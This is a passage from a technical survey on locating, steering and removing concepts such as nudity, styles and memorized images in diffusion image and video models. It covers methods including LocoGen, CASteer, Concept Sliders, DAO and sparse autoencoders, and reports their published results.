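OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, has the same control locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the locations depend more on the architecture than on the training data. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so it may have left the locations unchanged.

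DeepFloyd is the exception because the relevant layers change with the prompt. The layers that determine who appears as "the British Monarch" start at layer 6, while those for "the President of the United States" start at layer 12. Although both prompts test the same kind of knowledge, finding the layers for one does not help with the other. A safeguard that needs a new search for every prompt is of little use against new prompts.

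The 2023 and 2024 results on cross-attention seem to disagree because the two experiments measure different things. Causal tracing restores one layer while the others still work from a corrupted prompt, and a single cross-attention layer rarely compensates for that. LocoGen withholds the concept from a few layers, and the others cannot supply it. LocoGen's result is more useful for removal, though the team tested it on styles, objects and facts rather than on nudity or violence.

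### Blocks in diffusion transformers

FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, and trying every window in a large transformer is slow. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, rank the blocks first and intervene afterwards. Their ranking uses the attention contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_{h} A^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \right\rVert_2$$

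For each head $h$, $A^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that converts the head's output back to the network's width. Attention sinks get low scores because the formula includes the value vector.

The team averages the contributions of the concept's tokens over image positions, prompts and random seeds, and selects the $K$ blocks where this average is highest. To check the selection, they give those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert". In FLUX, this takes one run for each prompt. The text tokens from the neutral run replace those entering the selected blocks in the original run.

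They applied this to three transformer models, FLUX, SANA and PixArt-α. The test set covers 1,108 artists, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities, 20 landmarks, 40 animals and 50 sensitive subjects, such as "a naked woman" and "a dead body covered in blood".

How many blocks carry a concept depends on the model and the concept. SANA concentrates most knowledge in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spreads it more widely. In FLUX, withholding the concept from the top blocks suppresses copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more than animals. Concepts in the same category can also differ widely. Four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks were enough to remove the recognizable style of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh about 12. A safeguard that always changes the same number of blocks would therefore change too many for some concepts and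 too few for others.

With six blocks in PixArt-α, the ranking worked nearly as well as an exhaustive search over adjacent windows and took about one twenty-eighth of the time. The ranked blocks lowered a style-similarity score from 0.848 to 0.778, while the exhaustive search lowered it to 0.767. The ranking counts only what the prompt's words contribute, so it could miss important blocks in a model like Qwen-Image, where template tokens carry much of the prompt's meaning.

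### Layers in video models

Video models add a time dimension, so a concept could be in more places. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) avoid the denoising network and instead search the T5 text encoder of two video models for the layer where a concept is easiest to separate from everything else. They then subtract the concept at that layer with a sparse autoencoder. In Wan2.2-5B, they chose layer 2 for a springer spaniel, layer 6 for a parachute and layer 18 for nudity.

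They also tested suppressing nudity at every second layer. The untreated model showed nudity in 67.3% of frames, and its videos scored 23.1 for consistency with the prompt. Intervening at layers 2 to 16 cut nudity to between 1.5% and 11.2% of frames, but consistency fell to between 5.0 and 11.0. At layers 18 to 22, consistency stayed between 16.5 and 19.3, but 13.4% to 32.9% of frames still showed nudity. A removal rate can therefore be misleading on its own, since intervening at the layers that removed the most nudity mostly made the videos stop following their prompts. The exact figures also depend on settings, as another test in the same paper reports 10.9% for layer 18 instead of 32.9%.

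In *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, Liu and Zhang (2026) searched the denoising network for violent motions such as kicking. They set the verb's text vectors to zero in all 30 cross-attention layers of Wan2.1 and measured how far a motion score fell. It fell by 1.53 for pushing, 1.07 for biting and 0.72 for kicking, but punching did not weaken at all. They then reduced the position signal that identifies each frame. At zero, the videos became almost still and lost even the movement of the camera. The signal is clearly necessary for kicking, but it is equally necessary for every other motion, so it can't be used to suppress just one.

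Attention heads may be a more selective target. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) distinguishes temporal heads, which link frames, from spatial heads, which relate patches within one frame. It finds that the temporal heads follow the motion of a reference video more closely. This separates motion from layout but does not distinguish between different motions.

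Other interventions suggest that video models don't share a layout. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) disturbed one block at a time in three models and measured how this affected whether scenes looked physically plausible. Blocks 0 to 8 mattered most in one version of Wan, the first few blocks in CogVideoX, and both the early and late blocks in LTX. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026), swapping activations in certain middle layers strongly affected how a video solved a reasoning task. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* also warns that the blocks where information is easiest to read may not be the ones that most affect the output, so a detector and an intervention may belong in different places.

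### When a concept settles

Intervening at the right layer may have no effect if it happens at the wrong denoising step. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) measured when a concept can still enter an image by switching prompts partway through generation. For example, they start with "a realistic photo of a person", change it to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and let the model finish. A vision-language model then checks whether the person looks old. Repeating this for every step and many random seeds gives the probability that switching at a given step will add the concept to the image.

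In tests of about 800 concept descriptions on five models, weather, season, time of day and style had to enter the denoising process early, while age and gender could still be added until the middle. Concepts that fit the scene badly, such as a horse in a living room, had to enter unusually early. In models that follow a straight path from noise to image, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, concepts became fixed sooner than in the older models, which leaves less time to intervene.

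For safety, how late a concept can be removed matters more than how late it can be added. The team also tested removal by switching from a prompt with the concept to one without it, but did not use the results as a main measure because they were less stable across concepts and models. The curves for adding a concept are therefore only a rough guide to how late one can be removed.

Motion in videos also seems to form in the early denoising steps. *Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) describes a method that copies motion from a reference video by training and intervening only during those steps.

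### The Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle

Switching prompts shows when the text can still change the image, but not which details the network has already determined that the prompt doesn't specify. To study these, Yamamoto and colleagues trained the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO) to answer questions about Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's activations. DAO is built on the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. A small convolutional network compresses the activations of all the image tokens into 64 vectors. These vectors replace the internal states of 64 placeholder tokens placed before a question, and Llama then writes an answer.

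The team trained a separate oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28-step process, using about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generations. Some questions are about things in the prompt, and others are about details the model added, such as the color of a letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a".

At all three steps, DAO answered more accurately than a larger vision-language model that was given the partly finished image. Its accuracy was low when the team withheld the activations or shuffled them between images, so its answers depended on the activations and not on the question alone.

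Layout and lighting were readable early, and finer details later. For details missing from the prompt, accuracy on material and color improved mostly between steps 6 and 13, while accuracy on the number of objects improved mostly between steps 13 and 21.

Color is an awkward case, because Görgün and colleagues list it among the things that settle early. The two tests may be measuring different kinds of color, since one adds a color through the prompt and the other asks about colors that the prompt left open. Yamamoto and colleagues also point out that a correct answer from DAO is evidence that the information is present, but a wrong one could mean either that it is absent or that DAO failed to read it. An operator could therefore stop a generation if DAO reports a weapon early on, but an early "no" would not be enough to clear the image.

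DAO can also help locate the components behind an attribute. The team generates two images from the same noise with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "red door" and "blue door". For each component $c$ of the denoising network, they compute

$$\text{score}_c = \left\langle\, w_c(u_a) - w_c(u_b),\; \bar{g}_c \,\right\rangle$$

where $w_c(u_a)$ and $w_c(u_b)$ are the component's outputs in the two runs, and $\bar{g}_c$ is the average gradient of DAO's preference for one answer over the other. A high score means that the component's output differs between the runs in a way that should change DAO's answer. The gradient makes it possible to estimate all 1,375 components, mostly attention heads and feed-forward layers, without swapping them one by one.

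The estimates held up when the team actually swapped components between the two runs. Swapping the four highest-scoring components changed the attribute in 56.2% of images, and swapping the top 32 changed it in 86.3%, compared with 12.5% for 32 random components. So about 2% of the components were usually enough to determine attributes such as door color, wetness and the main subject.

However, some of those components are not specific to any one attribute. Feed-forward layers in the early blocks, especially the one in block 0, ranked near the top for every attribute and at every step tested. They appear to matter for image generation in general, so suppressing them to remove one concept would probably damage others. The remaining top components varied by attribute and are better candidates for a precise intervention.

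Finally, the team used DAO to steer images. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on the denoising network so that DAO would give the desired answer at step 6, for example "pencil" instead of "photography" as the medium. They compared this with Concept Sliders, which trains a similar adapter from a pair of contrasting prompts, and with a version that replaced DAO with a vision-language model. They limited how much each method could change the image on average, measured by DreamSim, a visual distance. The table shows how often the attribute appeared.

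| Method | DreamSim up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAO | 40.6% | 67.6% | 81.2% |
| Concept Sliders | 16.8% | 56.6% | 75.8% |
| Vision-language model | 16.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% |

DAO's advantage is greatest when the image is allowed to change least, the condition that matters for precision. But the test involved adding eight harmless attributes (four art styles, sepia tones, plain compositions, golden-hour light and rain), and removing a harmful one may be harder. The team also tested only one image model and used another AI model to judge the results, without checking its judgments against people's.

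### Memorized images as a test of localization

Memorization is a stricter test of localization because the target is one known image and a copy is easy to recognize. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training images almost pixel for pixel when given their captions, regardless of the starting noise.

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek et al., 2024) traced this copying to individual neurons. Its method, NeMo, searches the value layers of the U-Net's cross-attention, where a neuron is one entry of the layer's output. For a memorized caption, it switches off neurons whose activations are far outside their usual range, continuing until the copying stops. It then switches them back on, first by layer and then one at a time, to find the ones that bring the copying back.

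NeMo's localization was excellent by the standards of the experiments above. For images that the model copied exactly, it found a median of four neurons, and 28 captions depended on just one. Switching off the same number of random neurons had no effect. Switching off up to 750 of the neurons NeMo found did not noticeably reduce image quality.

Two years later, *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), co-written by all five NeMo authors, overturned this interpretation. It tested NeMo and a second pruning method, Wanda, with inputs other than the original captions. The table shows the share of memorized images that each model still reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

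| Treatment | SD 1.4, original captions | SD 1.4, other inputs | SD 2.0, original captions | SD 2.0, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 100% | – |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% | 0% | 53% |
| Retraining the whole model | – | 2% | – | 6% |

Pruning broke the link between the caption and the image, but the image was still in the model. The picture did not come from the new inputs alone, since the same approach reproduced almost none of the images that the model had not memorized. These inputs were numbers rather than written prompts, so the danger is greatest when people can download the model.

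The study also found that the methods were inconsistent about where the responsible weights were. NeMo located them in four of the seven layers examined, and Wanda found some in all seven. Some of this difference is expected, because NeMo prunes value layers and Wanda prunes feed-forward layers. Stronger evidence of inconsistency is that each method's selections also varied between inputs that produced the same image. Wanda's selections overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo's overlapped by more than 80% in all but the first layer, but that figure is inflated because layers where it selected nothing counted as perfect agreement. For both methods, the overlap between inputs for one image was no higher than the overlap between captions for different images.

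These results make it necessary to distinguish between controlling a concept and storing it. A part of the model controls a concept if changing that part changes whether the concept appears, at least for the inputs tested. It stores the concept only if the model cannot produce the concept without it, whatever the input. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already allowed for this distinction in 2024, writing that the neurons they identified trigger the copying and other parts of the U-Net carry it out.

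LocoGen, the block rankings and DAO's component scores are all evidence of control. That evidence can be enough for an operator who runs the model, watches the activations and faces only written prompts. But it only weakly supports the claim that editing a few layers has removed a concept from a model that others can download.

A memorized image is a much narrower target than nudity or violence, so the recovery rates do not carry over directly to concepts. Still, to remove memorized images, Kowalczuk and colleagues abandoned localization and retrained all of the model's weights against many different inputs for each image. This worked, and image quality did not fall. When they trained only a LoRA adapter, the memorized images remained.

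## Extracting a direction for a concept and steering along it

Once researchers know which layers and steps matter for a concept, they must decide what to change there. A simple option is steering, which adds a vector to the activations during generation or subtracts it from them. The vector is called a concept direction, and moving activations along it makes the concept stronger or weaker. Steering can remove most nudity from a model's images without retraining. However, it often changes other attributes too, and some concepts do not vary along a straight line.

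### The U-Net bottleneck

A U-Net shrinks its grid of activations in stages and then enlarges it again. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, proposed editing images at the narrowest point, the bottleneck, and called the space of its activations h-space. They added a vector to the bottleneck activations during part of generation, without changing the model's weights.

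*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) explains that h-space suits editing because a vector that adds a smile to one face also adds one to others, and lengthening the vector strengthens the smile. Vectors can also be combined, so adding a smile vector and an age vector changes both attributes.

Kwon and colleagues found each vector through an optimization guided by CLIP. Haas and colleagues showed that an average is enough:

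$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i^{+} - q_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $q_i^{+}$ is the bottleneck activation for an image with the attribute and $q_i^{-}$ is the activation for one without it. The example images were the generated faces that an attribute classifier scored highest and lowest. A few examples gave a stable smile direction in h-space, while the same calculation on the starting noise needed more than 200 examples.

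The bottleneck holds only part of the image information, because a U-Net's skip connections carry some of it around the bottleneck. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two faces, features such as gender were exchanged but the backgrounds stayed the same. The main directions of variation in h-space were harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms than in models trained on faces. Diffusion transformers have no such bottleneck, so newer methods steer elsewhere.

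### The standard recipe

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, apply the same averaging to cross-attention outputs. The recipe has five steps.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach".
2. Generate both images in each pair from the same starting noise, and save the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step.
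3. For each layer and step, average the outputs over all image positions and pairs, keeping the prompts with the concept separate from those without it.
4. Subtract the average without the concept from the average with it, and rescale the result to length one.
5. In later generations, subtract a multiple of this vector from the layer's output at each image position.

The subtraction in step 4 cancels whatever the two prompts share. Using many pairs reduces the influence of accidental differences, so the team combined 15 subjects with 14 settings to make 210 pairs for nudity. For Snoopy, they found 50 pairs worked about as well as more.

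For SDXL, the vectors come from SDXL-Turbo, a version that needs only one step, and each layer's vector is then used at all 30 steps of the full model. Processing the 210 prompt pairs took 28 minutes on one graphics card. Researchers use similar averages to steer language models, for example along a direction that controls whether the model refuses a request. Sparse autoencoders can also provide directions, without using prompt pairs.

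### How much to subtract

Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers and the unit direction for nudity is $d = (1, 0)$. Images of clothed people average 1 along this direction, and the current activation is $x = (2.5, 4)$. An operator could delete the nudity component or reset it to its neutral value $\mu = 1$:

$$x - \langle x, d\rangle\, d = (0, 4)$$

$$x - \left(\langle x, d\rangle - \mu\right) d = (1, 4)$$

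Deletion overshoots because it sets the value to 0, while the normal value for a clothed person is 1. Later layers may then receive inputs unlike those in training. Deletion would also change the activation for an image without nudity, from $(1, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$, while a reset would leave it unchanged.

CASteer normally overshoots even further. Its rule for a cross-attention output $c$ and steering vector $s$ is

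$$c' = c - \beta\,\langle c, s\rangle\, s$$

A strength of $\beta = 1$ deletes the component, and the usual setting of $\beta = 2$ reflects it, turning $(2.5, 4)$ into $(-2.5, 4)$. Gaintseva and colleagues chose reflection because it preserves the vector's length. It also removed more nudity. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 282 exposed body parts in SDXL's ordinary images, 86 after deletion and 27 after reflection. Reflection may compensate for layers that the method doesn't steer and that put some of the concept back. When the team compared strengths, they didn't test resetting the component to neutral, so a smaller correction might have worked as well.

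Reflection can also create the concept it is supposed to remove, because it moves an activation at −1 along the nudity direction to +1. To prevent this, the team added a clipping rule that steers only the positions where the component along that direction is positive. On SANA, which has cross-attention layers, steering at a strength of 4 reduced detections from 91 to 21 without clipping and to 2 with it.

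The rule adapts to each image position because it multiplies the vector by $\langle c, s\rangle$, the amount of the concept found there. Subtracting a fixed 2 would take the example activation to $(0.5, 4)$, but it would also take a clothed person's $(1, 4)$ to $(-1, 4)$. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, fixed subtraction at strength 2 raised FID (Fréchet inception distance) on ordinary captions from 14 to 55, compared with 13 for the adaptive rule. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of two sets of images, and is lower when they are more alike. Fixed subtraction also barely removed Snoopy, lowering his CLIP score from 78.5 to 72.7, while the adaptive rule lowered it to 45.8.

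### How precise the steering is

With clipping, CASteer reduced nudity detections in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 646 to 7. The next-best method in the comparison, which uses sparse autoencoder features, left 18, and UCE left 182.

CASteer is less precise when concepts are closely related. With Snoopy removed, the model still drew Mickey Mouse when asked, but the pictures differed considerably from the originals, with an FID of 93. SPM, a competing method, changed them less, with an FID of 22. But SPM removed Snoopy less reliably, and human raters still saw him in 44.4% of its pictures, compared with 3.3% of CASteer's.

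Broader categories of harm were harder to suppress. The team averaged the directions for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity into one. Using this vector reduced the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that automatic detectors flagged as inappropriate from 48.9% to 25.6%. This result can't be compared directly with the nudity counts because the measures differ, but about half the problem remained. The average of seven directions may not closely match any one of them, and hate is also a much less visual category than nudity.

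CASteer requires cross-attention layers, so it does not apply directly to FLUX. *SHIFT* (2026) adapts the method by subtracting a direction from the output of a whole FLUX.1 block. Each block adds its result to its input, and the two prompts in a pair may already have produced different inputs. A direction for the block's full output includes this earlier difference, which a direction for the attention output alone would miss. In tests, steering the full output suppressed concepts at least as well as steering only the attention output, and did less damage to other concepts.

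### Learned directions in the weights

Instead of averaging activations, researchers can train a small change to the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a LoRA adapter that works like a dial for one attribute. For age, the adapter learns to make the network's prediction for "person" equal to

$$\epsilon(x, c_t) + \eta\sum_{p}\left[\epsilon(x, (c_+, p)) - \epsilon(x, (c_-, p))\right]$$

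where $c_t$ is "person", $c_+$ is "old person", $c_-$ is "young person" and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Each $p$ is an attribute that should stay the same, such as a particular race. Including $p$ in both prompts keeps the slider from learning that old age goes with one race.

The adapter changes a weight matrix from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \alpha BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 change requires storing 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The user sets $\alpha$ during generation, and a negative value reverses the effect. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the adapter changes the layer's output by an amount that depends on the layer's input activation, but only along a few directions.

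Gandikota and colleagues compared their age slider with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits attention maps. The slider raised the CLIP score for the desired age by 3.93, compared with 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt, and changed the rest of the image less (LPIPS of 0.06 compared with 0.15). The other attributes they measured were hair, skies and rust, so the results show good control of harmless attributes but do not test the removal of harmful ones. *FreeSliders* (2025) offers similar control without training.

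### Choosing the layers, steps, strength and region

Steering too few layers may have little effect. When Gaintseva and colleagues tried to remove the anger from a portrait in SDXL, steering any single cross-attention layer had a negligible effect. Steering most of these layers worked better but could alter the layout or turn the subject into a different person. Broken images are a sign of steering the wrong kind of layer. The team got them when it steered layers outside cross-attention.

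The best layers to steer also depend on the concept. Steering only the last 36 cross-attention layers of SDXL removed Van Gogh's style and disturbed other artists' styles less than steering every layer, but it removed Snoopy less completely. This agrees with LocoGen's results, since the last 36 layers include the ones it found for style but not the ones it found for objects.

The best layer to steer can vary with the prompt, even for one concept. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) introduce a toolkit that runs the same intervention at different layers and steps and compares the results. They used it to add spectacles to characters in SDXL-Turbo, training a low-rank change to activations on about 1,000 examples. For Simba, the change worked in the early layers, which shrink the grid. For Jack Sparrow, it worked best in the late layers, which enlarge the grid, although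 the image also differed most from the original there. These are only a few example prompts, but they are a reason to test a layer on varied subjects before relying on it.

Timing involves a similar compromise, since starting too early can change the composition, and starting too late can alter only the concept's surface and leave its shape in place. Concept Sliders stay off for the first steps to preserve the layout. This makes sense for aging a face but is risky for removing a weapon, which may already be in the composition when the slider turns on. H-space methods edit during the early steps. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still follows this schedule, then stops editing the activations for a while and adds fresh noise in the last steps.

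If the steering strength is too low, the concept remains visible, and if it is too high, image quality drops. The safe range differs between models. Raising CASteer's strength from 2 to 4 without clipping increased FID from 13 to 51 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but had almost no effect on SDXL's FID.

Limiting the change to one region can protect the rest of the image. CASteer does this automatically because it subtracts most where the activation matches the concept. In a picture of Snoopy, the match was already strong at the right positions in the first denoising step, but it was weak everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or a dog. Haas and colleagues let the user mark a region, such as the eyes, and search for the directions that most change the network's prediction within it. The region is probably too large if the background shifts, and too small if outlines or reflections are left over.

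### Why a direction that detects a concept may not control it

A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize a concept from activations. The weights of a linear probe define a direction, but steering along it may not affect the concept in the image. Training can settle on any combination of activations that predicts the concept, whether or not later layers use that combination to draw it.

Suppose the first number in an activation is nudity plus brightness, and the second is brightness alone. A probe can measure nudity perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But subtracting that direction from an activation lowers the first number and raises the second, which makes the picture brighter as well as less nude. The direction that changes only nudity is $(1, 0)$, which is a worse detector because brightness also affects the first number.

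A difference of means can also pick up unrelated attributes when the examples are unbalanced. Haas and colleagues computed a direction for glasses, added it to faces, and measured the effect with CLIP. The score for glasses rose by 0.32, but the scores for age and gender changed by 0.68 and 0.66. People with glasses in the training data were probably older on average, so the direction included age.

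The team reduced this effect by subtracting the part of the glasses direction that overlaps with each unwanted one:

$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\, v_2$$

After this correction for the other attributes, the effect was 0.38 on glasses, 0.13 on age and 0.07 on gender. But the effect on hats grew from 0.14 to 0.36, so the new direction added hats almost as strongly as glasses.

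Paired prompts avoid some of these correlations but can introduce others. Gaintseva and colleagues examined what a CASteer vector contains by replacing the cross-attention outputs with the vector and generating images. The vector for "hat" produced only women in hats, and its prompt pairs included "a girl with a hat". A nudity vector with the same flaw could change images of fully clothed women.

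As in video models, the layers where a concept can be detected may differ from those that control it. Snoopy could be located from one SDXL layer, but no single layer was enough to remove anger. The comparison is only suggestive because the concepts differ. DreamReader includes a method that steers along the gradient of a trained probe. This is designed to change the probe's output, so judging whether the concept itself has changed requires looking at the finished image.

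### Do concepts follow straight lines?

All of these fixed vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each high-level concept as a straight direction in its activations. If this is true for age, adding more of the same vector should change the person in an image from child to adult to pensioner. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, had already derived local directions from the geometry around each point instead of using a single global direction.

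Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the idea on FLUX.1 with ten concepts, each at five ordered levels. For hair, the levels were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. They generated images at all five levels from the same noise and compared what block 18 added to the image tokens. This block matters for such attributes, since removing its whole contribution erased the hair's curl and the later blocks did not restore it.

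For every concept, the three middle levels lay well away from the straight line between the first and the last. Every middle level scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7, on a scale from 0 for a change exactly along the line to 1 for a change at right angles to it.

Their method, KANSteer, therefore fits a curve through the five levels. An encoder $e$ converts an activation $x$ into a single number, its position along the curve. A decoder $\gamma$ converts a position back into a point in activation space. To move an activation by an amount $\alpha$, the method adds

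$$\gamma(e(x)+\alpha) - \gamma(e(x))$$

When the curve is straight, this is the usual fixed vector multiplied by $\alpha$, but when the curve bends, the direction depends on how curly the hair already is. Both parts are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build their output from adjustable one-variable curves.

The team discarded about 1% of the image positions before fitting because a few had activations more than 100 times the median and would have dominated the calculation. Removing those positions from the block's contribution did not visibly change the image.

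The table compares KANSteer with a straight direction fitted to the same five levels. FID measures the distance between the steered images and those the model produced when prompted directly for each level. Directional CLIP measures whether the image changed in the intended way, so higher is better.

| Model | FID, straight | FID, curved | Directional CLIP, straight | Directional CLIP, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
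| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 47.9 | 28.6 | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 38.2 | 28.3 | – | 0.149 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 46.7 | 33.8 | 0.053 | 0.110 |

The team fitted the curve only on the one-step model, so the gains on the other two show that it transfers. How much the curve helps depends on the concept. The path for hair curliness bends a lot, while the path for age is close enough to a line that straight steering still reaches old age, though it tends to skip the stages in between. In the one-step model, the curve still leaves 47% of the variation between levels unexplained, compared with 62% for the straight line.

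### Whether curvature matters for removal

Curvature matters most when an operator wants to adjust a concept's strength. A company that allows swimwear but not nudity, for example, would need to stop partway. In the tests on FLUX.1, linear steering often kept the original attribute at first and then jumped to the far end, which would make such a policy hard to apply.

Complete removal depends less on the path, because a straight direction can connect the two ends even if the activations between them lie off it. However, it can remove extreme cases and leave part of the milder ones. Suppose clothed people have the activation $(1, 4)$, partly nude people $(2, 6)$ and fully nude people $(3, 4)$. The direction between the ends is $(1, 0)$. Resetting the component along this direction to its neutral value of 1 moves full nudity to $(1, 4)$, the clothed activation, but moves partial nudity to $(1,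 6)$, which is still two units away from it.

CASteer's results on SDXL fit this pattern. At strength 2 without clipping, detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 104 to 4, while those of bellies, feet and armpits fell from 178 to 23. About 4% of the explicit detections remained, compared with 13% of the milder ones. A simpler explanation is that clothed people can also have bare feet or armpits.

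An operator could include partial nudity in the prompt pairs and remove two or three directions instead of one. In the example, removing a second direction, $(0, 1)$, would remove what the first one misses, but it would also change anything else that uses that direction. The number of directions would need careful testing, as it did for SafeRoPE. Butt and colleagues did not test harmful concepts or removal, so it is still unknown how far the representations of nudity or violence bend in FLUX.1, and how much removing a straight direction would leave behind.

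## Training a sparse autoencoder on a denoising network

Computing a concept direction from paired prompts requires someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions, called features, from unlabeled activations, and researchers then work out what each one represents. SAEs trained on SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion and FLUX have produced many recognizable features, such as hats, faces and a cartoon look. But an SAE can reconstruct a layer's activations almost perfectly while leaving most of its features unused, and training doesn't guarantee a feature for any particular harmful concept.

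### How an SAE separates concepts

Most numbers in an activation respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) give the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. A model represents far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts have to share those numbers. Each concept gets a direction, and only a few concepts are present at any one place in an image.

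Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model uses them to represent three concepts. Skin is $(1, 0)$, sand is $(0, 1)$ and rust is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A first number of 0.6 could mean some skin or a completely rusty surface. If an SAE has three features and can use only one at a time, it has to describe $(0.6, 0.8)$ as rust, because neither skin nor sand can reproduce it alone.

The SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

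$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The TopK rule then keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training adjusts the weights and offset to minimize the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$. Some SAEs limit the number of active features in other ways. An L1 SAE adds a penalty on the total strength of all features, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a minimum strength that each feature must exceed to be active.

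A feature that is never among the $k$ largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so training does not change it and it stays useless. Researchers call it a dead feature. The common remedy is an extra loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. This does not always work, as the experiments on FLUX showed.

### Choosing the training data and the dictionary

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler et al., 2024) trained the first SAEs on the internal activations of a text-to-image model. It used SDXL Turbo, and later work used its choices as a template.

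The team read activations from four of the eleven SDXL Turbo blocks that take in information from the prompt, choosing the four with the greatest effect on the image. For each block, they trained an SAE on the block's update, meaning its output minus its input, so the SAE describes what that block contributes. Training on the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds, would instead capture everything the model has computed so far, but it wouldn't reveal which block computed it.

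Each block produces a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The team trained one SAE for the whole grid, treating every position as a separate example, so a feature's strengths across the grid form a map of where it is active. But the 256 examples from one image are not independent. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* that neighboring positions have similar activations, and they suggest an encoder that accounts for this.

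The amount of training data grows with the number of denoising steps. One step gives 256 vectors per image, and 50 steps give $16 \times 16 \times 50 = 12{,}800$. Surkov and colleagues used one step and 1.5 million prompts, which produced 384 million vectors per block. Each vector has 1,280 numbers, so storing them at two bytes per number takes about one terabyte. Saving all 50 steps of a slower model for the same prompts would take about 49 terabytes per block.

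Although the SAEs were trained only on SDXL Turbo's one-step mode, they still reconstructed activations well in its four-step mode and in the ordinary SDXL model. Active features also changed little between steps for most of the denoising process.

The remaining choices are the size of the dictionary and $k$, the number of features that may be active at once. Reconstruction improved whenever Surkov and colleagues increased either, so reconstruction alone can't determine the best values. A larger $k$ also gives a person more features to consider when interpreting an activation. Surkov and colleagues' best SAEs had 5,120 features, four for every number in the activation, with 160 active at a time. For FLUX, Shabalin and colleagues evaluated a dictionary of 64,000 features with 64 active.

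### What the features do in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench to test whether features affect the image. It is a set of paired prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same sentence with "bunny" instead of "pig". They generated both images from the same noise, outlined the animal in each, and ranked the features by how much larger their share of the total activation was in one outline than in the other. They then generated a new image while subtracting the target animal's top features and adding the source animal's.

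In eight of nine kinds of edit, transferring SAE features brought the image closer to the desired description than transferring neurons or whole activations did, for the same amount of visual change. The exception was deleting an object, the edit that matters most for safety. A common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture. Transferring whole activations was also highly effective, so the SAE's main advantage is finer control rather than a stronger effect.

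The four blocks seem to have different roles. Features in one block worked best for changing color, material, background and style, while features in another worked best for adding, removing or changing objects. A third block appeared to set the composition in manual edits, although its features were seldom selected in the benchmark. The bottleneck block had little effect in either test. These results broadly agree with LocoGen, which also found different SDXL layers for style and objects.

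In the ordinary SDXL model, classifier-free guidance amplifies only the difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt, so much of the effect of adding a feature to both cancels out. Surkov and colleagues therefore add the feature to the prediction with the prompt and subtract it from the one without.

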